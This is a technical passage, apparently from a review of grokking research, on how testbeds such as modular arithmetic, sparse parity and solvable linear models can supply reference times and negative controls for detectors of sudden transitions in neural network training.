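Noise-driven escape is useful for testing detectors whether or not it explains grokking. In the simplest version of the theory, a trapped network has the same small chance of escaping at every step, so escape times follow an exponential distribution. With a mean of 5,500 epochs, half the runs would escape before epoch 3,800, a tenth before epoch 580 and a tenth after epoch 12,700. Random starting weights cause much less spread in the transition times of Saxe and colleagues' two-layer network, where doubling the starting strength brings half-height forward by only 0.12τ for s = 3 and 0.35τ for s = 1.

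The theory therefore gives no single reference time for all runs. An experimenter can still date each escape afterwards, for example as the moment when the missing mode's strength passes a small threshold, and score alarms against that date. Testing the theory means comparing the distribution of escape times with the predicted one. This takes many runs, since even 50 give the mean only to within about 14% (one standard error).

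Early warning is also limited when the chance of escape is constant, because a network that has been in the trap for 5,000 epochs is no closer to leaving than one that has been there for 500. A detector can give real warning only once the crossing has begun, and the crossing is short. If a detector appears to warn thousands of epochs ahead in such a system, the most likely explanations are a drifting statistic or a reference time set too late.

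### Delays and thresholds in other solved models

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* solves a model with one layer, which learns to copy a fixed linear rule from random inputs. Its key setting, λ, is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When λ is close to 1, some directions hardly vary in the training set. Errors along them barely affect the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they count fully in the test loss. For λ below 1, the delay between the rises in training and test accuracy is approximately

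delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

At λ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the short formula gives a delay of about 56,000 steps. But the error tolerance of 0.001 in the paper's plots isn't small enough for this approximation to be accurate, and the fuller expressions for the losses give a delay of only about 20,000 steps. For testbed use, it is better to compute the time from the losses and use the short formula only for rough estimates.

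For one layer, the paper derives the losses and checks them against training runs. For two linear layers, it finds a solution by treating a changing quantity as constant, and for a nonlinear hidden layer it relies on simulations and an argument about very wide networks. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies provable grokking in ridge regression, a linear method with a weight penalty. The one-layer model computes its answers the same way before and after its accuracy jumps, so it can serve as a negative control for detectors meant to find new mechanisms. An alarm at the jump would show that the detector responds to the accuracy measure.

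Other solutions concern nonlinear networks but don't give a time. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analyse networks that learn a cubic function or modular addition. Their theory applies at equilibrium, after noisy training has run for so long that the distribution of weights no longer changes. For the cubic task, everything depends on one combination of settings:

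u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions, N the width, σ² the noise level and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. For one cubic function, new states appear at u ≈ 30.2, in which some neurons align with the function and others still do not. Rubin and colleagues call the transition first-order because this mixture resembles water droplets forming in vapour. Because u grows with n², a network at u = 20 needs about 23% more examples to reach the threshold.

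Rubin and colleagues derive this threshold in the limit of large networks and datasets, and their simulations match the predicted weight distributions well. But their approximation averages away the gap between training and test performance, so they show that gap in simulations with finite datasets instead. Later work disputes the order of the transition. Ersoy and Wiesner cite a study that found no barrier of the proposed kind and described grokking as a slow, glass-like relaxation. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes training networks of several sizes and ruling out a smooth change before investigating the transition's order.

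Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, come closer to linking a calculated threshold to training. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, so one can draw each feature as an arrow in a plane. Regular polygons of arrows are points where the loss surface is level, and for some of them Chen and colleagues derive both the loss and the LLC:

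| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five arrows | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Five arrows, with the sixth feature's bias positive | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Six arrows | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The theory concerns a Bayesian posterior, which spreads probability over all possible weights according to how well they fit n examples. The posterior favors low loss with a strength proportional to n, but it favors a low LLC with a strength that grows only as ln n. As n increases, the posterior therefore jumps from solutions with five arrows to solutions with six, and sampling experiments confirm this.

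SGD runs also move between polygons, with the estimated LLC rising as the loss falls. Chen and colleagues observe these transitions but don't derive their times, and they hypothesize a link to the Bayesian transitions. The known values are still useful for checking a detector based on the LLC. The last two arrangements have the same LLC although their losses differ by 22%, so a network that moved directly from one to the other would show no lasting change in the LLC.

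### Known final weights

Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives formulas for the final weights of a two-layer network that answers every modular addition question correctly. Each hidden neuron applies one cosine wave to the first number and another of the same frequency to the second, then adds the results and squares the total. Squaring produces a wave that depends on the sum of the two numbers, and the output layer matches this wave to the right answer.

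Later work strengthened the connection to trained networks. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found qualitatively similar weights after training on sums of four numbers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem about networks that separate right from wrong answers by the largest possible margin. If such a network performs addition modulo a prime P and has at least 4(P − 1) hidden neurons, each neuron must use a single frequency, and the network must use all (P − 1)/2 frequencies. For P = 113, the minimum is 448 neurons, and the network must use all 56 frequencies.

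None of this gives the step at which a network starts using those waves or finishes building them. Gromov reports that regularization and adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, make grokking happen after fewer epochs. Networks whose final weights follow the same formula can therefore have very different training times. The formula can supply a progress measure, such as the similarity between the current weights and the cosine solution, but a researcher still has to choose a threshold to identify a specific training step from that measure.

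### Noise and false alarms

The two-layer linear network is a poor test of false alarms because its curves have no noise. Setting s = 0 creates a negative control by removing a mode from the task, but the mode's strength then only decays from its starting value, so an alarm that requires a tenfold increase can never fire. Adding noise to the curve could produce false alarms, but their rate would depend on the noise the experimenter chose.

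Gradient flow leaves out batch noise and the instabilities that large learning rates cause. Whitening removes the correlations between input features that would otherwise make some directions much slower to learn than others. Linear layers leave out changes in which neurons respond to which inputs. Saxe and colleagues expect their solutions to describe some nonlinear networks early in training, when small weights keep the networks nearly linear, but to lose accuracy as the weights grow. For these networks, the formula is therefore less reliable during the rise, where a reference time is needed, than on the plateau.

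## Modular arithmetic as a reference case

No formula gives the step at which a transformer will learn modular addition, so the reference time has to come from a progress measure.

The network takes two numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of them and tests it on the rest. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4, and the network has to infer the missing sums from the training examples.

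*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the delayed rise in test accuracy on tables of this kind. In its best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly moved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to match it. Weight decay helped more than any other change tested, and networks needed less than half as much training data with it as with most of the others.

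Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for p = 113, with strong weight decay. Every step used the whole training set, so each epoch was a single step. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

### The Fourier algorithm

The network places the numbers around a circle. It picks a whole number k, called the frequency, and sets w = 2πk/p, so that the number a sits at angle wa. The embedding, which is the list of values the network learns for each symbol, stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs with the standard trigonometric identities:

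cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer gives every candidate answer c a logit, a raw score, and the highest logit wins:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is largest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p, because adding p goes once round the circle and returns to the same point.

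Take 3 + 5 with p = 7 and k = 1, so that w is about 51.4°. The embeddings hold cos(3w) = −0.901 and sin(3w) = 0.434 for the first number, and cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975 for the second. The identities give

cos(8w) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(8w) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

and the seven candidates get these logits:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
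|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network answers 1, which is the remainder of 8 after division by 7.

With p = 113, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right one. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five key frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. Four more networks with other random seeds used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies.

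### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Two progress measures follow from this. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network performs using only the general mechanism. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. It measures how well the network can answer from memory, because a memorised solution should be spread over all frequencies and lose little when a few are missing.

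In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases:

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | – | falls | falls sharply |

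The visible jump comes in the last phase because the logits combine a memorised part and a general part. On a training question, both favour the right answer. On a test question, the memorised part adds something close to noise, and the general part determines the answer only once it outweighs that noise. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network could generalise earlier if they removed everything but the key frequencies. Weight decay eventually removes the memorised part too, because the general mechanism fits the training data with smaller weights and the memorised part increases the weight penalty while improving the fit very little.

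The boundary at epoch 9,400 is less sharp than it appears in the table, since restricted loss keeps falling after it. All five seeds finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, so each run needs its own reference time.

Both measures need the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. It gave broadly similar curves, but it still assumes that the network will solve the task with waves of this sort.

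### Clocks and pizzas

That assumption doesn't always hold. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call the one above the "clock", because it adds angles. The "pizza" instead averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint of a and b lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends only on (a + b) mod p, so the network can find the answer from the slice in which the midpoint falls. The logits differ by one factor:

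clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example with p = 7, the clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for every pair. The pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 lie almost opposite each other. Networks compensate by using several circles, so a pair with a low logit on one circle gets a higher one on another.

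Zhong and colleagues also used the factor to test which algorithm a network uses. They measured how much the correct answer's logit varied when a − b was held fixed, as a share of its overall variation. This share was 0.17 in a network whose attention they had fixed to a constant, and 0.85 in a standard transformer. They also compared how the output responded to small changes in each input. The responses were almost identical in the first network, as the pizza formula predicts, and clearly different in the second. When they varied how much of the normal attention a network kept, they saw a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased, and the switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks.

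Many of their networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Among one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that formed circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. These figures are weak evidence about standard transformers, because the amount of attention was set at random for each run and the test for a circle was strict. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Fourier algorithm in every network they trained with weight decay that generalised, including two-layer networks and networks trained with other primes. It is still worth checking which algorithm the network learned in each run before using that algorithm's progress measure.

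Restricted loss wouldn't work as that check because, by these formulas, it should fall in both kinds of network. Keeping only the waves in a + b replaces the pizza network's extra factor with its average, about 0.64, for every pair, so restricted loss would also hide which pairs are hard for the network.

### Other operations

A progress measure can also miss a transition completely. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) tracks two measures of the embedding while transformers learn various operations modulo 97. Frequency density is the share of waves more than half as strong as the strongest, so it falls when a few frequencies take over. The coefficient ratio compares the cosine and sine parts at each frequency, and falls when one of them dominates.

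| Operation | Frequency density | Coefficient ratio |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | falls | stays high |
| a × b | stays at its maximum | falls |
| ab + b | falls | falls |

Networks can grok all three operations. Someone who validated frequency density on addition and then applied it to multiplication would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened inside the network.

The flat reading may come from the order of the labels, though, rather than from a different kind of algorithm. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime is addition with the numbers relabeled. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from the zeroth to the fifth are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. For a network given only arbitrary symbols, the two tasks are the same except for the questions that involve zero. Recomputing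 frequency density with the numbers ordered by exponent would show whether multiplication has a few key frequencies after all.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the algorithm to any finite group, a set of elements with a rule for combining two of them, subject to a few conditions. The paper's networks turn each element into a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network then scores each candidate answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for "combine a and b, then undo c", which is largest when that matrix changes nothing. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the cosines and sines from before.

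A group usually has several such sets of matrices, called representations, and a network may learn more than one. Chughtai and colleagues' main example was the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network learned one representation at around epoch 250 and another at around epoch 50,000. The early one records only whether a reordering amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Knowing that raises the chance of guessing the right answer from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60, which hardly shows on an accuracy curve. A run like this needs at least two reference times. An alarm at epoch 250 would be correct, even though it comes about 50,000 epochs before the second change. Chughtai and colleagues also found that which representations networks learn, and in what order, varies with the random seed.

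### Runs that do not grok

Modular arithmetic offers more kinds of negative control than most testbeds, and they don't all control for the same thing.

Random labels remove the pattern, so test accuracy stays at chance and these control runs can't grok however long they train. The drawback is that memorising noise differs from memorising part of a regular table. Internal statistics can also rise in these runs. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured how much attention heads differ in how widely they spread their attention. Over 15 runs with random labels, the measure peaked at 0.087 on average, which is of the same order as in transformers with very small heads that were learning real addition. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but an alarm threshold low enough to detect learning in the small-head transformers would probably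 also be triggered by many of the random-label runs.

Turning off weight decay is a closer match, because the data stay the same. The networks of Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without some regularization, and in the example they plot, excluded loss never rose, so the general mechanism apparently didn't start to form. But the famous run of Power and colleagues also lacked weight decay and generalised after nearly a million steps, so a run without weight decay is a control only for a stated length of training. Among networks with other kinds of regularization, those with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, grokked in all three seeds at two dropout settings, while those with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

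Another option is to reduce weight decay without removing it. Verma estimates from 210 runs that the boundary between memorising and grokking is at a weight decay of 0.016, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.020. Near the boundary, runs with identical settings can grok or only memorise depending on the seed, so the runs that only memorise are very closely matched controls. In a separate set of runs that pooled four operations and two network sizes, 7 of 40 grokked within 10,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.003, and all 40 did at 0.07. The boundary depends on the architecture. It was 0.051 for a feed-forward network without attention, so at a weight decay of 0.03 most transformer runs would grok, while the feed-forward runs would all be controls.

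Whether a network groks depends partly on how much training data it gets. With p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30–50% of the addition table. Networks trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs, and those trained on 60% or more generalised at once. The networks trained on 10% or 20% may only have needed more time. Power and colleagues found that for permutations of five objects, the median time to generalise rose by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed in the region of 25–30%. If modular addition followed the same rule from 30% down to 20%, a delay of 10,000 steps would grow to between 290,000 and 580,000 steps, far longer than Nanda and colleagues' runs.

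Networks trained on plenty of data are early generalisers and share the ambiguity described above. They learn the same Fourier algorithm without the delay, so they are controls for grokking but not for the formation of the mechanism.

Changing the size of the starting weights can also produce runs with or without grokking, using the same data. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) plots loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss is typically L-shaped, low for every size above a certain point, while test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data straight away but generalises only after its weights have shrunk into that range. On this account, starting with smaller weights should turn grokking into ordinary learning. Liu and colleagues report that they could eliminate grokking on algorithmic data and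 induce it on images, text and molecules.

Some operations seem to resist generalisation whatever the settings. Power and colleagues saw no generalisation on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within their training limit, even when they trained on 95% of the table. The labels follow an exact rule, so these runs resemble real training more than runs with random labels do, but they might generalise if trained for longer.

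### Accuracy that collapses late

The label of a run that groks can also change. Verma trained four-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for 20,000 epochs, with five seeds at each of four weight decay values, and counted how many still generalised at the end.

| Weight decay | Runs that kept their accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

In the run that Verma describes most fully, test accuracy rose within the first few hundred epochs but had fallen to 46% by epoch 20,000. This collapse is far worse than the brief dips below 95% that Hampton and colleagues counted. Verma compares it with a late collapse that Prakash and Martin reported earlier in 2026 as "anti-grokking". Verma also suggests that collapse is concentrated at higher weight decay, but five seeds per setting are too few to show that. A split as uneven as 5 of 5 against 3 of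 5 could easily arise by chance if the true rate were the same at every setting.

Earlier experiments may have stopped too soon to see this. In Verma's set-up an epoch takes about ten weight updates, so 20,000 epochs are nearly 200,000 updates, five times as many as in Nanda and colleagues' main run. The outcome is also hard to predict. Verma trained a classifier on measurements from epoch 1,000 to predict whether a run would keep its accuracy, collapse or never grok. On runs with new levels of weight decay, the area under its ROC curve was 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), below the 0.85 that Verma had set in advance as the minimum for calling it a predictor.

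A run that groks and later collapses counts as "not yet grokked" if stopped at epoch 50, a success if stopped at epoch 1,000 and a failure if stopped at epoch 20,000. Someone who labels runs by final accuracy would treat it as a negative control and count a correct alarm at the original transition as false. Labelling each run by its whole accuracy curve avoids this and gives the collapse its own reference time.

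## Sparse parity and progress hidden by a flat loss curve

In the grokking runs described so far, the training loss falls early, so the network is clearly learning something. On sparse parity, a network trained on new examples at every step can show no visible improvement in loss or accuracy for most of the run and then quickly solve the task.

In the sparse parity task, each input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of those bits, the same k for every input, and the network is not told which k. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares the task to finding which k of n switches control a light bulb, when flipping any one of the k changes the light.

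Suppose k = 3 and the label is y = x₁x₂x₃. If x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the label is −x₃, which is +1 half the time. The same is true for other values of x₁ and x₂, so no single bit or pair of bits helps predict the label. A triple with two correct bits doesn't help either, because x₁x₂x₄ matches the label only when x₃ = x₄, which happens half the time. With n = 50 there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible triples of bits, and all but one predict the label at chance.

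The difficulty is computation rather than data. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong triples, so checking every triple would usually require only about 20 examples.

### How long networks take

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) established the task as a testbed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped responses, simplified transformers, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. With n up to 30 and k from 2 to 4, every architecture could reach 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps, although the transformers and the narrowest networks needed batches of at least 16 examples. They counted a setting as successful if at least 5 of 25 runs solved the task at some learning rate. Because this threshold is low, a run that hasn't learned by step 100,000 is a doubtful negative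 control.

The number of steps grew as n^O(k), a power of n whose exponent is at most proportional to k. This is close to a known limit for statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from noisy averages over the data. They need on the order of n^k queries to learn parity, and *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a version of the limit with n^(k−1) examples. This kind of limit also applies to gradient descent with noisy gradients, whatever the architecture. Learning times grew more steeply at larger n, so the match holds only for small problems.

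Faster methods exist for noise-free labels because each example can be treated as a linear equation. Those methods would fail if 49% of the labels were flipped at random, but the networks still learned under that condition.

Almost all the architectures had a long plateau followed by a rapid drop in error. The exceptions were two-layer networks with polynomial responses and at least 100 hidden neurons, whose error fell steadily from the start. These networks are a useful comparison when testing a detector, because they learn the same task without the sudden change.

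### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues explain how a network can make progress when every partial guess scores at chance. Their simplest example is a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. In a version with n = 50 and k = 3, the neuron adds up the bits, subtracts 7, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is therefore active only when at least 29 of the 50 bits are +1.

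Let the loss be −y times the output, so that it falls when the output agrees with the label. The gradient for weight i is then

gradient = −average of (y × xᵢ × active)

where "active" is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Since any bit multiplied by itself is 1, the product y × xᵢ depends on whether bit i is relevant:

- For the relevant bit x₁, y × x₁ = x₂x₃, a product of two bits.
- For the irrelevant bit x₄, y × x₄ = x₁x₂x₃x₄, a product of four bits.

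When the neuron is active, most bits are +1, so any two of them agree slightly more often than they differ. The two-bit product averages about +0.0050, while the four-bit product averages only −0.0002. A gradient step therefore raises each relevant weight by 0.0050 times the learning rate and barely changes the others.

The difference in size between these two kinds of average is called the Fourier gap, because functions on ±1 inputs can be written as weighted sums of products of bits, much as ordinary signals can be written as sums of waves. In general, one kind of average uses products of k − 1 relevant bits, and the other uses products of all k relevant bits and one irrelevant bit. For a neuron that responds to the majority of the bits, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so measuring it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. In the example above, the noise in the average gradient becomes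 as small as the signal after about 6,600 examples.

The proof for ordinary two-layer networks covers only even k, starting weights of +1 or −1, and very large batches. For other starting weights and activation functions, Barak and colleagues computed the gap numerically on small problems and often found it comparable to the majority function's.

### Why accuracy stays flat

A relevant weight can grow a lot before the network's answers improve. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that splits the input into k blocks, each containing one relevant bit, then takes a weighted sum in each block and multiplies the sums together. With the same loss as before and continuous, noise-free training, the irrelevant weights stay fixed. For k = 3, a relevant weight v grows at the rate v². If all weights start at 1, v = 1/(1 − t), where t is the elapsed time as a fraction of the time v takes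 to become infinite.

Let c be the correlation between the sign of a block's sum and the relevant bit in that block. The network's answer depends on all three signs, so its accuracy is approximately (1 + c³)/2. For an input of 3,000 bits, this gives:

| Share of training time | Relevant weight | Correlation in each block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.05 | 50.006% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.25 | 50.8% |
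| 95% | 20 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 98% | 50 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled, but the test set would need about 60 million questions for the gain in accuracy to equal one standard error. The average loss has fallen from −1 to −8, but that change is also too small to detect because losses on individual examples vary by about 32,000. An alarm set to go off when the relevant weights have grown tenfold would do so at 90% of the training time, when accuracy is still 50.8%.

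### Measures of hidden progress

Barak and colleagues followed three quantities during the plateau. The most direct is the size of the relevant weights, which begin to drift as soon as training starts. The loss visibly improves only once these weights are larger than all the irrelevant ones. The moment this happens could serve as a reference time based on the mechanism, since the experimenter knows which bits are relevant.

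The Fourier gap can also be recomputed during training. For a single neuron with a sine-wave response, it was positive at the start and then tended to grow, which the theory doesn't explain.

The third quantity is the largest change in any weight since the start:

ρ(t) = max |w(t) − w(0)|

This doesn't require knowing the relevant bits, so it could be computed in a real run. But it rises from the first step in any run, because batch noise moves the weights too. Movement from noise grows roughly as √t, while the drift of a relevant weight grows as t, so the drift eventually dominates. In the single-neuron example, with batches of 32 and an unchanged gradient, the drift of one weight equals its movement from noise after about 200 steps. Picking out the largest change among 50 weights would take longer.

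The paper also plots ρ for training on pure noise, where ρ grows visibly more slowly. This is a proper negative control, but Barak and colleagues present the plots as a preliminary exploration and don't set an alarm rule. Their results show that a signal exists before accuracy rises, but don't include a lead time or a false-alarm rate for detecting it.

Random search could also produce a flat curve followed by a jump, but without any progress during the flat part. Suppose a program guesses one of the 19,600 triples at random until it finds the right one. The median search takes about 13,600 guesses, but 1% of searches finish within 197. As with noise-driven escape, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long the search has run, so a detector would have no progress to find before the jump.

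Networks behave differently from a random search. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that learned far sooner than the median. Runs with the same starting weights but different batches learned at similar times. Very wide networks also gained much less speed than they would have if each neuron searched independently. A simulated random search would still be a good control for a detector, because any apparent early warning would be a coincidence or an error in the analysis.

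### Sparse and dense subnetworks

A network learning sparse parity groks when it trains repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples. Barak and colleagues found that with too few examples the network never generalised, and with many it generalised without a delay. Varying the training set size therefore produces both grokking runs and two kinds of comparison run on the same task.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, with n = 40 and k = 3. At regular points in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as long as the predictions stayed the same. The number of neurons left is the network's effective sparsity.

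While the network was fitting only the training set, its predictions depended on a large, dense group of neurons. After grokking, they depended on six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons are enough for a different one to respond to each combination of three bits, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. They describe grokking as a competition in which the weights of a few neurons grow rapidly while those of the others decay, until the sparse group determines the output.

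Effective sparsity is practical to monitor because it can be computed from the training data alone, but it changed at the same time as the test loss, so it gave no early warning. The weights of the final sparse group began to grow slightly earlier, but identifying that group requires the finished network. Merrill and colleagues believe that this growth causes grokking, though their evidence is mainly the order of events. Their test set had only 100 examples, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points at chance, so they could easily have missed an early improvement in accuracy.

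A similar coincidence appears in transformers. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) trained a four-layer transformer repeatedly on the same data, with n = 20 and k = 6. The loss dropped to zero when all the attention heads had become sparse, meaning each concentrated on a few positions.

### Many parities in one run

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, combined 500 parity tasks into one dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is switched on to select a task, followed by 100 ordinary bits. Each task has its own three relevant bits. The i-th most common task has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.4), so in a batch of 20,000 examples the most common task appears about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

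The loss on each task stays flat and then drops, but at different times for different tasks. The total loss averages over these drops, so it declines smoothly. A detector that uses only the total loss could therefore miss hundreds of real transitions. The times at which the separate task losses drop can be used as a reference to check the detector.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solved a simplified version. Their model has every parity function built in and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. For a skill with frequency p, the strength r follows

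r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−pt))

where r₀ is the starting strength and r = 1 means that the skill is fully learned. The unit of time absorbs the learning rate and the size of the target. This is the logistic curve of the two-layer linear network again, with frequency now setting the pace.

Real networks also have to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by slowing the model by a factor of 22, which they chose by fitting the model to a network trained on a single skill. With no further fitting, the model predicted roughly when a network with 1,000 hidden neurons would start to learn each of five skills. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning them because some of its neurons lagged behind. The formula is therefore more reliable for the start of a transition than for its end.

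### Three skill frequencies

In an example with three skills, the frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each skill starts with a strength of 0.001. The total loss is half the sum of p(1 − r)² over the skills, where p is a skill's frequency and r is its strength, so the steepest fall in loss from each skill is proportional to p².

| Frequency | 5% learned | 50% learned | 95% learned | Steepest fall in loss (rarest skill = 1) |
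|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 16.4 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 13.2 | 23.0 | 32.8 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 39.6 | 69.1 | 98.5 | 1 |

The network starts learning one of the two more common skills before it has finished learning the other. It starts learning the rarest skill only after it has nearly finished both. A good detector should therefore report three transitions and show that the first two overlap.

A detector that reports a transition whenever the loss falls faster than 10% of its maximum rate would report only one, because the rate stays above that threshold from the first common skill through the second and never reaches it for the rare skill. Lowering the threshold to 2% would detect the rare skill but still count the two common skills as one transition. Counting peaks in the rate would find all three transitions on this noise-free curve. But the rate between the two common skills falls only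 to about two-thirds of the next peak, so moderate noise or smoothing could hide the dip.

Changing the skills' frequencies changes how much their learning overlaps, as changing the mode sizes did in the linear network. With this starting strength, a skill must be at least 2.5 times as common as the next to be 95% learned before the next is 5% learned. In the dataset of Michaud and colleagues, the most common task is 2.6 times as common as the second, but the second is only 1.8 times as common as the third. Under this model, nearly all neighbouring tasks after the first pair would overlap.

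Reference times should still come from each run's own skill losses. In Nam and colleagues' formula, learning time is proportional to 1/p, but Michaud and colleagues found it was closer to 1/p^0.81. A skill six times rarer would then take about 4.3 times as long to learn instead of six times. As a negative control, the experimenter could randomise one skill's labels without changing its frequency, so the network sees the same inputs but has nothing to learn from them.

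### Detectors on parity since 2025

Little recent work runs detectors on sparse parity. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 use the task to test ways to speed up grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) does this with a new optimiser on problems as large as n = 400 with k = 2. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compares several methods by the number of epochs they need, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses parity as one of its two test problems. Methods like these could be used to test detectors, since an alarm that tracks the transition should fire earlier when the transition happens earlier.

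*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) comes closer to a detector study. It measures changes in a network's internal representation separately from changes in the layer that reads out the answer. The paper reports that these measures reveal hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and group composition without task-specific analysis. If that holds up, a detector could use them without prior knowledge of the relevant bits or the final mechanism, but it would still need an alarm rule and a false-alarm rate.

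Existing progress measures can fail on a new task even when it resembles the original one. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapted measures from sparse parity and modular addition to a simpler problem, in which a network decides whether two integers have the same parity. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. Parameter movement levelled off early in training, and a measure of feature amplification changed at about the same time as the test loss.

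## In-context linear regression and the task-diversity threshold

A network trained on in-context linear regression can change from one good solution to another, whereas a network learning sparse parity goes from guessing to solving the task. Both regression solutions have exact formulas, so an experimenter can measure at every checkpoint which one the network's answers are closer to, even without knowing how the network computes them.

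In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. Here the input is a series of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each x is a list of D random numbers and

y = w · x + noise

The rule w is a hidden list of D coefficients that stays the same throughout a sequence, and w · x is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x. For each x, a transformer predicts y from that x and the earlier (x, y) pairs.

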